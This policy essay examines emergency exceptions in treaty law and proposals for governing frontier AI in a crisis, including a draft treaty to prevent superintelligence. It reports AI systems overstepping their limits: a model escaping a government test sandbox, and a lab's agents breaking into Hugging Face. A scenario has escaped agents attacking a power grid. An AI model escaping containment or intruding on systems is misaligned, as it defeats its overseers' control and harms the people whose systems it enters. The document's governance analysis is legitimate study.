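A plan would limit discretion if it gave someone outside the chain of command a decision to make. For example, a company's staff could pause an agent for an hour in response to a single alarm. An independent tester would have to confirm the danger before the pause could last more than a day, and a regulator would need a judge's approval to keep the model offline for more than a week. If the regulator didn't get approval in time, the company could lawfully restart the model.

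The Chinese guidelines, RAND, and Wasil and colleagues all call for drills, but there is little public evidence of what drills for AI emergencies have shown. Real incidents provide some evidence instead. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the isolation of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so even specialist government testers cannot assume their containment will hold.

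Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work, The Straits Times reports. Safeguards against hackers had also obstructed the defenders, a problem that a good drill might have found earlier. Governments and developers could approve trusted defenders in advance, as they did for Mythos 5, and give them access under agreed security rules. A hospital under attack would then have a usable model immediately, without a minister having to waive a safety rule.

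## Treaties when a state pleads its survival

States have long pleaded survival as a reason to break or leave treaties, and a treaty on frontier AI would have to deal with the same plea. A state can leave the treaty, ask other states to excuse a breach, or invoke an exception in the treaty itself. These routes differ mainly in whether anyone other than that state may judge if the danger was real.

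### How a state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article X, as given in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, lets a party withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state which events it means.

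The word "decides" in Article X leaves the judgement to the withdrawing state. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, explains that withdrawal does not depend on whether the state's allegations are objectively true. General international law arguably requires the state to decide in good faith, but the treaty assigns nobody to check that it has. Article X is therefore very close to a self-judging clause, although the state must follow a procedure to use it.

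### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. The IAEA soon suspected that it had not declared all its nuclear material and asked for a special inspection. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), its stated reasons were a threatening military exercise and the inspectors' lack of objectivity.

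The three months gave other governments time to respond. The Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider, the United States opened talks, and in June North Korea suspended its notice with one day left. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* wrongly credits the suspension to a visit by former president Jimmy Carter, who went to Pyongyang a year later. His visit helped produce the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its main reactor complex in return for fuel oil and reactors less suited to making weapons.

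The deal broke down in late 2002. American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the oil stopped shipments. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT because the United States was threatening it with a pre-emptive nuclear attack and a blockade. It also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", as quoted in PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003).

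North Korea claimed that it owed only one more day's notice, having served the rest in 1993. Suppose an employee who must give three months' notice resigns, withdraws the resignation on the last day, stays for ten years and then leaves overnight. Few employers would accept that the old notice still counted. North Korea could reply that it had only suspended its notice. But the NPT does not provide for suspending a notice, and one of the reasons given in 1993 was a military exercise that had long since ended. If North Korea was relying on new American threats, it needed to give new notice.

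Lawyers and governments have supported three answers to when, or whether, North Korea left:

- **On 11 January 2003.** This was North Korea's position. Kirgis thought it might be correct even if the notice was too short, because Article X words the three months as a promise and not as a condition for leaving. A state harmed by the short notice could then claim compensation.
- **On 10 April 2003.** On this view the January announcement started a new three-month period. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, describes this as the generally held view, although the treaty's parties have never adopted it in a joint statement.
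- **Never.** Japan maintained in April 2003 that North Korea was still bound, because it had not followed the proper procedure, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003).

Seven years after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, the International Peace Institute (2010) still listed the country's status as a matter of concern. North Korea's inspection agreement lasted only as long as its membership, but whether it was still a member made little difference to the inspectors, because it had expelled them before announcing its withdrawal.

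### What Article X constrained

The three months' notice was meant to give the Security Council time to deal with a withdrawal that threatened peace, so it was useful only if the Council acted. *NPT Withdrawal* points out that, by North Korea's count, the Council had only one day. Most governments thought it had the full three months, but it did little in that time. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) records that the IAEA's board referred the case to the Council on 12 February by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council passed it to experts. On 9 April, after China and Russia had blocked a critical statement, the Council met in private and its members "expressed their concern".

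The UN Security Council could have imposed sanctions whether or not North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was lawful, because the Council's power to respond to threats to peace does not depend on that treaty. It did not impose any until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal* reports six nuclear tests since the withdrawal.

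Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compares North Korea's exit with the American withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles and had a similar withdrawal clause. Ahlström finds neither government's reasons persuasive and sees no sign that the duty to give reasons moderated either one. The United States left so that it could build defences that the treaty banned, while North Korea had already broken its obligations when it invoked the clause.

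The clause did not keep North Korea in the treaty, but it created a deadline in 1993 that both sides used for bargaining, and it required North Korea to leave openly. A state that has announced its departure is easier to confront than one that builds a bomb while claiming to be a loyal member. Whether the deadline would help again depends on what the government wants. North Korea wanted a deal in 1993, but by April 2003 it had concluded from the invasion of Iraq that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could protect it.

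Iran is now arguing about the same clause. After American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, legislators introduced an urgent bill to leave the NPT, citing Article X, as Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported in the spring of 2026. Attacks on inspected nuclear sites fit the words "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter" better than a military exercise did. In November one member of parliament told the Russian state news agency that the attacks had already pushed Iran out of the treaty and no further announcement was needed (TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*). That claim has no basis in Article X, which requires a decision and a notice. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had not decided to withdraw, still considered itself bound, and could leave only through the established procedure,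 according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

### The case the World Court could not decide

The NPT restricts who may have nuclear weapons but does not settle whether a state that has them may use them. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court responded with *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that does not bind states as a judgment would.

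The judges all agreed that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. By eleven votes to three, they found no complete ban on the weapons as such. They split seven to seven on the central paragraph, which passed on the casting vote of the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. Under that paragraph, using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but the Court "cannot conclude definitively" whether this holds in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake.

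The International Court of Justice (1996) reasoned that every state has a fundamental right to survival and that many states had long relied on nuclear deterrence. It also said that it lacked facts, because no state defending the limited use of small nuclear weapons had specified the circumstances that would justify such use or shown that it would not escalate.

The seven judges who voted against the paragraph had incompatible reasons. Abdul Koroma and Christopher Weeramantry thought nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. Weeramantry wrote that a rule permitting an act that could destroy civilisation might suit a "suicide club" but not a legal system. Vice-President Stephen Schwebel thought some nuclear threats were lawful and believed one had deterred Iraq from using chemical weapons in the Gulf War. Gilbert Guillaume argued that if the law is silent on the extreme case, states remain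 free to act as they see fit. Mohamed Shahabuddeen and Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had not given an answer, and Shigeru Oda thought it should never have taken the question.

Koroma gave the most practical warning, that the opinion would let the states that might use such weapons judge whether they were allowed to. Schmitt thought all emergency law led to roughly this result. Guillaume's reading would have that effect, but it goes further than the text. The unanimous paragraph on the law of armed conflict makes no exception for survival, and Bedjaoui, whose vote decided the matter, wrote that extreme self-defence cannot release a state from that law. He also thought it rash to rank the survival of a state above the survival of humanity. Still, the opinion leaves a government's lawyers a respectable argument for an exception, which is all they need in a crisis.

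### When necessity excuses a breach

A state that stays in a treaty can ask to be excused for breaking it. The general rule is in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a text by the UN's expert body on international law that courts often treat as a statement of existing law. Article 25 lets a state plead necessity only if it meets every condition:

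- **The danger.** A "grave and imminent peril" must threaten an essential interest. This need not be the state's survival, and may be an interest of the international community.
- **No alternative.** Breaking the obligation must be the "only way" to protect that interest.
- **Harm to others.** The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community.
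- **The obligation itself.** It must not rule out the plea. Many rules on warfare do, since they exist for desperate situations.
- **Clean hands.** The state must not have contributed to the situation.

Necessity can never excuse a breach of peremptory norms, the few rules that no state may depart from, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. Even when a plea of necessity succeeds, the treaty stays in force. The state must comply again as soon as the danger passes, and it may still owe compensation.

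The Commission drafted these limits with past abuse in mind. Its commentary calls Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914 perhaps the classic case. The German chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law", but the plea would fail under Article 25 because the invasion destroyed the essential interests of the states to which Germany had made its promises. The commentary also discusses the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed on American territory in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state demanded proof of a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

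The International Court of Justice applied the necessity test in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, fearing damage to its water supply and environment. The judges accepted that these were essential interests but found the danger too uncertain and distant, and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with it. They also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions, which is a bigger difference between necessity and Article X of the NPT than any difference in wording.

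### One crisis, opposite answers

Outside review does not guarantee consistent results. In late 2001 Argentina's economy collapsed, protesters died in riots, and the country had five presidents in two weeks. In January 2002 the government ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and stopped gas companies from charging in dollars. Foreign investors claimed that these measures broke Argentina's investment treaty with the United States, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

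Two of the American investors were CMS, which owned part of a gas pipeline company, and LG&E, which owned shares in gas distributors. Each had its own tribunal of three arbitrators, and one arbitrator sat on both. The tribunals considered the same measures under the same treaty.

| Condition | CMS tribunal (2005) | LG&E tribunal (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a grave and imminent peril? | The crisis was severe, but not severe enough to excuse the breach automatically | Yes, the state's political and economic survival was at risk |
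| Was this the only way? | No, Argentina had other options | Yes, it had to respond across the whole economy |
| Did it seriously impair another state's essential interest? | No | No |
| Had Argentina contributed? | Yes, substantially, through its own policies | The investors had not proved that it had |
| Result | Argentina owed about $133 million | Argentina owed nothing for December 2001 to April 2003, but was liable for earlier and later losses |

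Part of the difference comes from the burden of proof. The LG&E tribunal expected the investors to prove that Argentina had helped to cause the crisis, although Article 25 makes necessity an exception that the state must justify. It also relied mainly on a clause in the investment treaty that allowed measures necessary for public order and essential security, and used Article 25 as support. The CMS tribunal treated the two tests as the same. In 2007 a review committee called this a manifest error of law but had no power to annul the award on that ground.

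The phrase "only way" causes the most trouble. A government in a financial crisis always has some alternative, and economists will disagree about whether it would have worked. Hardly any plea can succeed if a tribunal takes the phrase literally, but necessity becomes much easier to invoke if the tribunal asks only whether the government's choice was reasonable. In 2010 another committee annulled part of an award to Enron because the tribunal had accepted an economist's view that Argentina had alternatives without first deciding what "only way" means in law.

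Both tribunals ruled years after the riots, so they could only decide who should pay, not stop Argentina from acting. That is often enough for a dispute about gas prices, but it would be little use against a breach that money cannot repair.

### Security exceptions in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a World Trade Organization member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed situations, including "war or other emergency in international relations". For decades the United States and others argued that these words let each member judge for itself.

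In 2019 a WTO panel rejected Russia's argument that the panel could not review its claim of a security emergency. Russia had restricted goods travelling by road and rail from Ukraine through Russia to Central Asia. The United States, as a third party, agreed with Russia that the panel could not review the claim. The panel read the security clause as letting a state judge for itself what is necessary, but it held that whether an emergency exists is an objective fact that a panel can examine. Political or economic disagreements with another state do not count as an emergency unless they lead to a military or public order problem. The state must also explain its security interest in good faith, and its measures must have at least a plausible connection with that interest.

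The panel refused to let Russia be its own judge, but Russia still won because the test the panel applied was easy to pass. Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014, and restricting trade across their border was plausibly related to that crisis. The ruling also gives an aggressor some comfort, because the clause applies regardless of who caused the emergency, even though that would have mattered under Article 25.

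Panels have since used the test to reject weaker claims. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible link between it and the Saudi refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating Qatari sports coverage. In December 2022 other panels ruled that a global surplus of steel was not an emergency in international relations that could justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

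The United States appealed the steel rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear any case since December 2019 because the United States was blocking new appointments. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so the steel rulings did not take effect. A government can therefore avoid even a well-designed legal test by disabling the court that applies it.

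### Belmarsh and the limits of a real emergency

Human rights treaties set separate tests for whether an emergency exists and how a state may respond to it. Under both the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN Covenant, a state may derogate only if an emergency threatens the life of the nation, only as far as strictly required, and never from the ban on torture. A state that derogates from the Convention must notify the Council of Europe, the organisation behind it.

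After the attacks of September 2001, the British government wanted to remove foreigners it suspected of terrorism. The ban on torture prevented it from deporting people to countries where they might be tortured, and it often lacked evidence it could use in a criminal trial. Parliament therefore let the home secretary detain such people indefinitely without charge. Britain derogated from the right to liberty to make this possible. It held many of the detainees in Belmarsh prison in London.

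Nine of them appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which ruled for them by eight to one in December 2004. Most of the judges deferred to the government and Parliament on whether there was an emergency, and Lord Bingham called that a pre-eminently political judgement. Lord Hoffmann alone found that terrorism did not threaten the life of the nation, and wrote that the real threat came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

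The majority instead found that the measure was disproportionate and discriminated by nationality. The government accepted that some British citizens posed the same kind of threat but did not detain them, which made it hard to argue that detaining foreigners was strictly required. The law also let a detainee go free by leaving for any country that would accept him, which made little sense if he was too dangerous to be at large.

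This division of labour suits judges. They rarely have the intelligence reports they would need to contradict a minister about a threat, but they can see from the text of a law and the government's own statements that a measure does not fit the threat it is meant to address. The approach has limits, since a government can answer an objection about discrimination by detaining suspects of every nationality. British judges also cannot strike down an act of Parliament. The Lords quashed the derogation order and declared the statute incompatible with the Convention, but the detainees stayed in custody until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects of any nationality. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights agreed with the Lords on both the emergency and the measure.

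### What keeps an exception narrow

The ban on torture had already limited the British government before any judge considered the emergency. Ministers disliked the ban but designed their policy around it, because no emergency would have let them derogate from it. Absolute limits work this way because nobody has to estimate the size of a danger to apply them. They fail by encouraging governments to deny that their conduct falls within the forbidden category, as American officials did after 2001 when they relabelled harsh methods of questioning as something less than torture.

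Requirements to give notice and state reasons are weaker. They do little unless someone else can reject the reasons, as the panel did with Saudi Arabia's, or use the notice period to negotiate, as American diplomats did in 1993.

Reviewers have occasionally rejected a state's claim that an emergency exists. Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967, suspended constitutional rights and claimed that communists were about to take over the country. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece under the European Convention. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined such complaints, heard witnesses and concluded in 1969 that there had been no emergency threatening the life of the nation. It also found that the regime had tortured prisoners.

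In December 1969, facing suspension from the Council of Europe, Greece left the organisation and withdrew from the Convention. The Convention requires six months' notice and keeps a departing state responsible for earlier breaches, so the findings against Greece stood. They did not bring down the regime, which lasted until 1974, and Greece returned only after it fell.

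## The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence and other international proposals

No treaty in force limits how powerful AI may become, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete draft of one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They concede that governments lack the political will to adopt it. After studying how North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they tried to design the agreement so that a state would gain nothing by leaving.

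### What the draft bans and how members would check

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft limits the computation used in training. It measures this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

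- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, members ban training. For further training of a model that already exists, the limit is 10²³.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, a member must report the run beforehand, with its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, anyone may train without asking.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

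Members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 of these chips would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, 1,000 would take about 12 days, and 10,000 little more than one day. Inspections, cameras and measurements of power use would help determine whether a data centre was training a model or only running an existing one. If this remained unclear, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The EU's AI Act exempts military AI, whereas the draft would only allow less intrusive inspections of military data centres.

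The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 21 days would take 7 days on the same chips a year later, and little more than 2 days the year after that.

The draft treaty concentrates on training because of an assumption that has become less plausible. In August 2025 the drafters thought existing models were probably not capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. By November 2026 Anthropic was worried enough about new models helping to build their successors to try a 14-day wait. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can substantially automate AI research, a treaty must also control its use, which requires more invasive monitoring.

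### Where a state could plead an emergency

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. Each country could also veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. A state could claim an emergency at five points.

| The plea | What the draft allows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold must change at once | The head of the technical body may change it immediately | The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it |
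| We need a larger model than the limit permits | The technical body may authorise exceptions for activities its head considers safe | The technical body oversees the run, and either council member can veto it |
| We must move our chips now | A state may skip the usual 14 days' notice and prior approval | It must report the move as soon as practicable, and the technical body checks afterwards |
| Someone is about to build superintelligence | Any member may take "Protective Actions", up to military force | The member needs credible evidence, and the council reviews the action |
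| Our supreme interests are in danger | A state may withdraw | It must give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters |

The 30-day expiry of emergency changes protects less than it seems to. The draft does not require these changes to tighten the rules, so the head of the technical body could raise a limit if keeping it seemed more dangerous. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s could train a model with about 250 times the normally permitted computation, and the model would still exist after the change expired. The main protection is that Washington or Beijing could veto the change before the 30 days are up.

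Like Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the withdrawal clause lets each state judge for itself whether it has grounds to leave, but the consequences of leaving are heavier. A departing state must remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or destroy them under supervision, and other members may still attack it if it then pursues superintelligence. A state that leaves to build superintelligence is very unlikely to give up its chips first, so the clause depends on the threat of force. The drafters mention a technical alternative, not yet available, in which the United States and China would each hold a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips.

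Protective Actions are the draft's largest emergency power. They include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The acting state decides whether its evidence is credible, which is made easier by a presumption that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. This would apply even to a group of hospitals that trained a medical model above the limits without permission. A state should try sanctions and other measures first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". It must publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, though it may delay this for security reasons. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the threat is over, when the target gives up its chips, or when the acting state is satisfied.

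The council reviews each action afterwards and can punish an unjustified one. But it decides by consensus, so the two most powerful members come close to judging for themselves whether their own actions were justified. If the United States had bombed a data centre, for example, its vote could block a finding against it.

### A secret training run that takes three weeks

Suppose American intelligence learns that another member has just begun a 21-day training run on 10,000 H100s in an undeclared building. The run will pass the legal limit after 28 hours and end at about 18 times that limit. The draft sets no deadline for the council or the inspectors, so the table is based on assumed times of three days for the council to approve an inspection, three for the inspection and two for a ruling.

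| Step | Deadline in the draft | Day completed |
|---|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | 1.5 |
| It explains itself | 5 days after the complaint | 5 |
| The council approves an inspection | None | 8 |
| The accused state opens the site | 24 hours | 9 |
| Inspectors examine it | None | 12 |
| The council rules and orders a remedy | None | 14 |

On these assumptions the procedure finishes with a week to spare. A member may also request an inspection without waiting for an explanation, which would bring the ruling forward to day 9. The draft's ban on research matters to this emergency procedure because a year of the usual progress in training methods would shorten the training run to 7 days, and the model would be finished before even that ruling.

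The timetable also assumes that the accused state cooperates, but that state must agree to the choice of inspectors and so can stall. While the inspectors wait for access, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but the draft does not mention the site's internet connection, through which someone could send the weights elsewhere.

If the accused state is China or the United States, the procedure may never get past the third step, because an inspection needs that state's vote. These are the two countries best able to carry out such a project. The draft treaty bases its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the convention's most useful feature, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours, with neither the accuser nor the accused voting. Copying that rule would require a larger council, since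 in a dispute between the United States and China, excluding both would leave nobody to vote.

Under the current draft, an American president who expected a Chinese veto could call the case time-sensitive and order an attack on the first day. The drafters hope their deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling. They admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its own security requires.

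### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that sees a rival approaching a decisive lead, or about to lose control of a dangerous system, threatens to disable the project. If the threat is credible, the rival holds back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests this may happen by default. It describes an escalation from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a model, and then to destroying data centres or chip factories.

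In the scenario above, a government that had already broken into the site's network could sabotage the training run on the first night. But it would also decide for itself whether there was an emergency, what evidence was enough, how far to go and when to stop, and it might do all of this in secret.

A threat to sabotage an AI project works only if the state making it can find the project. The draft treaty's appendix suggests that intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s from outside. It is unclear whether they can find clusters of 1,000, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A government that relies on sabotage would therefore miss some smaller projects, which better training methods would make more dangerous each year. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger, a missile launch, but governments have no agreed sign that an AI project is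 too dangerous to tolerate. A government might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. The targeted state might also mistake the sabotage for the start of a war.

In response to the charge that they are calling for attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing incentives that states already have, as analysts of nuclear deterrence did, and that careful management can discourage dangerous projects without escalation. The reply is fair in that data centres are vulnerable whether or not anyone writes about it, but it does not show that the threats would be stable. Starting with a small cyberattack lowers the risk of war, but the rival can repair the damage and move the project somewhere harder to find.

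The draft treaty accepts the same threat of attack and tries to regulate it. A member that attacks must state what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate if the attack meets the treaty's conditions, but states outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

### Whether sabotage could be lawful self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they act in self-defence. The draft bases Protective Actions on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, provided there is no time for anything else. That could cover a strike on a hostile state about to launch an AI-run assault on its neighbour's power grid. This exception fits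 loss of control badly, because a government that trains a dangerous model by mistake is not planning to attack anyone.

A state could answer that a right of self-defence is worthless if it begins only after everyone is dead. It could also cite the World Court's 1996 opinion, which left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. But that passage concerned a state already entitled to defend itself, so it does not remove the requirement of an attack. A plea of necessity would not help much either, because necessity cannot excuse aggression.

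State practice offers limited support for enforcing a treaty by force. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence against a future bomb, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The drafters cite later cases, including the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, reported in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that governments take such actions but don't establish that the law permits them. Iranian legislators then cited attacks on nuclear sites as a reason to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so using force to enforce a treaty can weaken it.

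Members also cannot make such attacks lawful by agreeing among themselves. The UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and a state that never joined the treaty has not consented to its terms. The draft has a stronger legal basis for mild sabotage against a fellow member. International law lets a state respond to a breach with countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as they do not involve force. Corrupting the files of an illegal training run might qualify as a countermeasure, but bombing the building that houses it would not.

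### Agreements kept ready for a crisis

Chatham House, a research institute in London, recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis, because officials have no time to negotiate from scratch during one. Its example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in cooling. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, years before governments were willing to accept it. Once they were willing, in 2016, they adopted it fairly quickly as the Kigali Amendment.

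The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence is only partly ready to use. Chatham House wants states to agree on the main duties, the wording and the outlines of enforcement in advance, but no government has negotiated this text, and several definitions and monitoring methods are left to later annexes. Even with a signed treaty, members would have 120 days to declare and consolidate their clusters, although the drafters think inspectors could reach the largest on the first day.

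Preparing a treaty in advance also shortens only the negotiation, not the ratification. The Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019, more than two years after its adoption. In the first days of an AI crisis, a much smaller commitment could be more useful, such as a one-page promise to suspend the largest training runs for 30 days, which leaders could announce at once without waiting for ratification. Chatham House suggests building agreements from separate parts that governments can combine to suit the crisis, and setting "red lines" in advance that would activate agreed protocols if crossed. It also wants countries to prepare domestic emergency powers with defined triggers and judicial limits, since a government cannot keep an international promise to halt a model unless national law lets someone halt it.

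### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

A crisis channel is the easiest arrangement to set up and the most likely to be useful on the first day. The US and Chinese governments had tried before, with official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the talks were also mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

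Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) counted more than two years without such talks. At their September summit in Washington, the two presidents set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry described the same two commitments but used the term AI. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

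None of this restricts AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi spoke more generally, calling for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Three days before the meeting, the US government had issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed.

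Shortly before Shenzhen, two practical questions about the channel were still open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what counts as an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash would each need different experts on the call.

Suppose agents from an American laboratory escape and break into a Chinese electricity company. American officials could call Beijing within the hour to say that Washington had not ordered an attack, ask it to hold off retaliation, and pass on technical details that would help engineers block the agents. But OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, so American officials might have nothing to report on the first day. Chinese officials would also have to decide whether to believe them. Using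 the line regularly for small incidents would help, because each side would learn what a truthful report from the other looks like.

In the case of the secret training run, the same line could carry the accusation immediately, rather than giving the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge it. The published commitments do not oblige the other side to answer, open a site or stop a run.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

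The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states invited. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the meeting in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A new scientific panel of 40 members presented a report there, warning that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. But the panel's chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its findings.

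In a later discussion of the summit, some participants saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. In the consultations beforehand, governments had prioritised building their own AI capacity, while most other groups prioritised safety. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that.

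A forum that meets once a year cannot respond to a crisis that unfolds in days. Chatham House says the same of multilateral talks in general, but values them because they give diplomats a common vocabulary to use in private when something goes wrong. The scientific panel could be more useful after a crisis, by helping to establish which precautions worked. The Security Council is the UN body that can meet within hours, but the United States and China both hold vetoes there, so it would have the same difficulty as the draft treaty's council in dealing with a secret project run by either of them.
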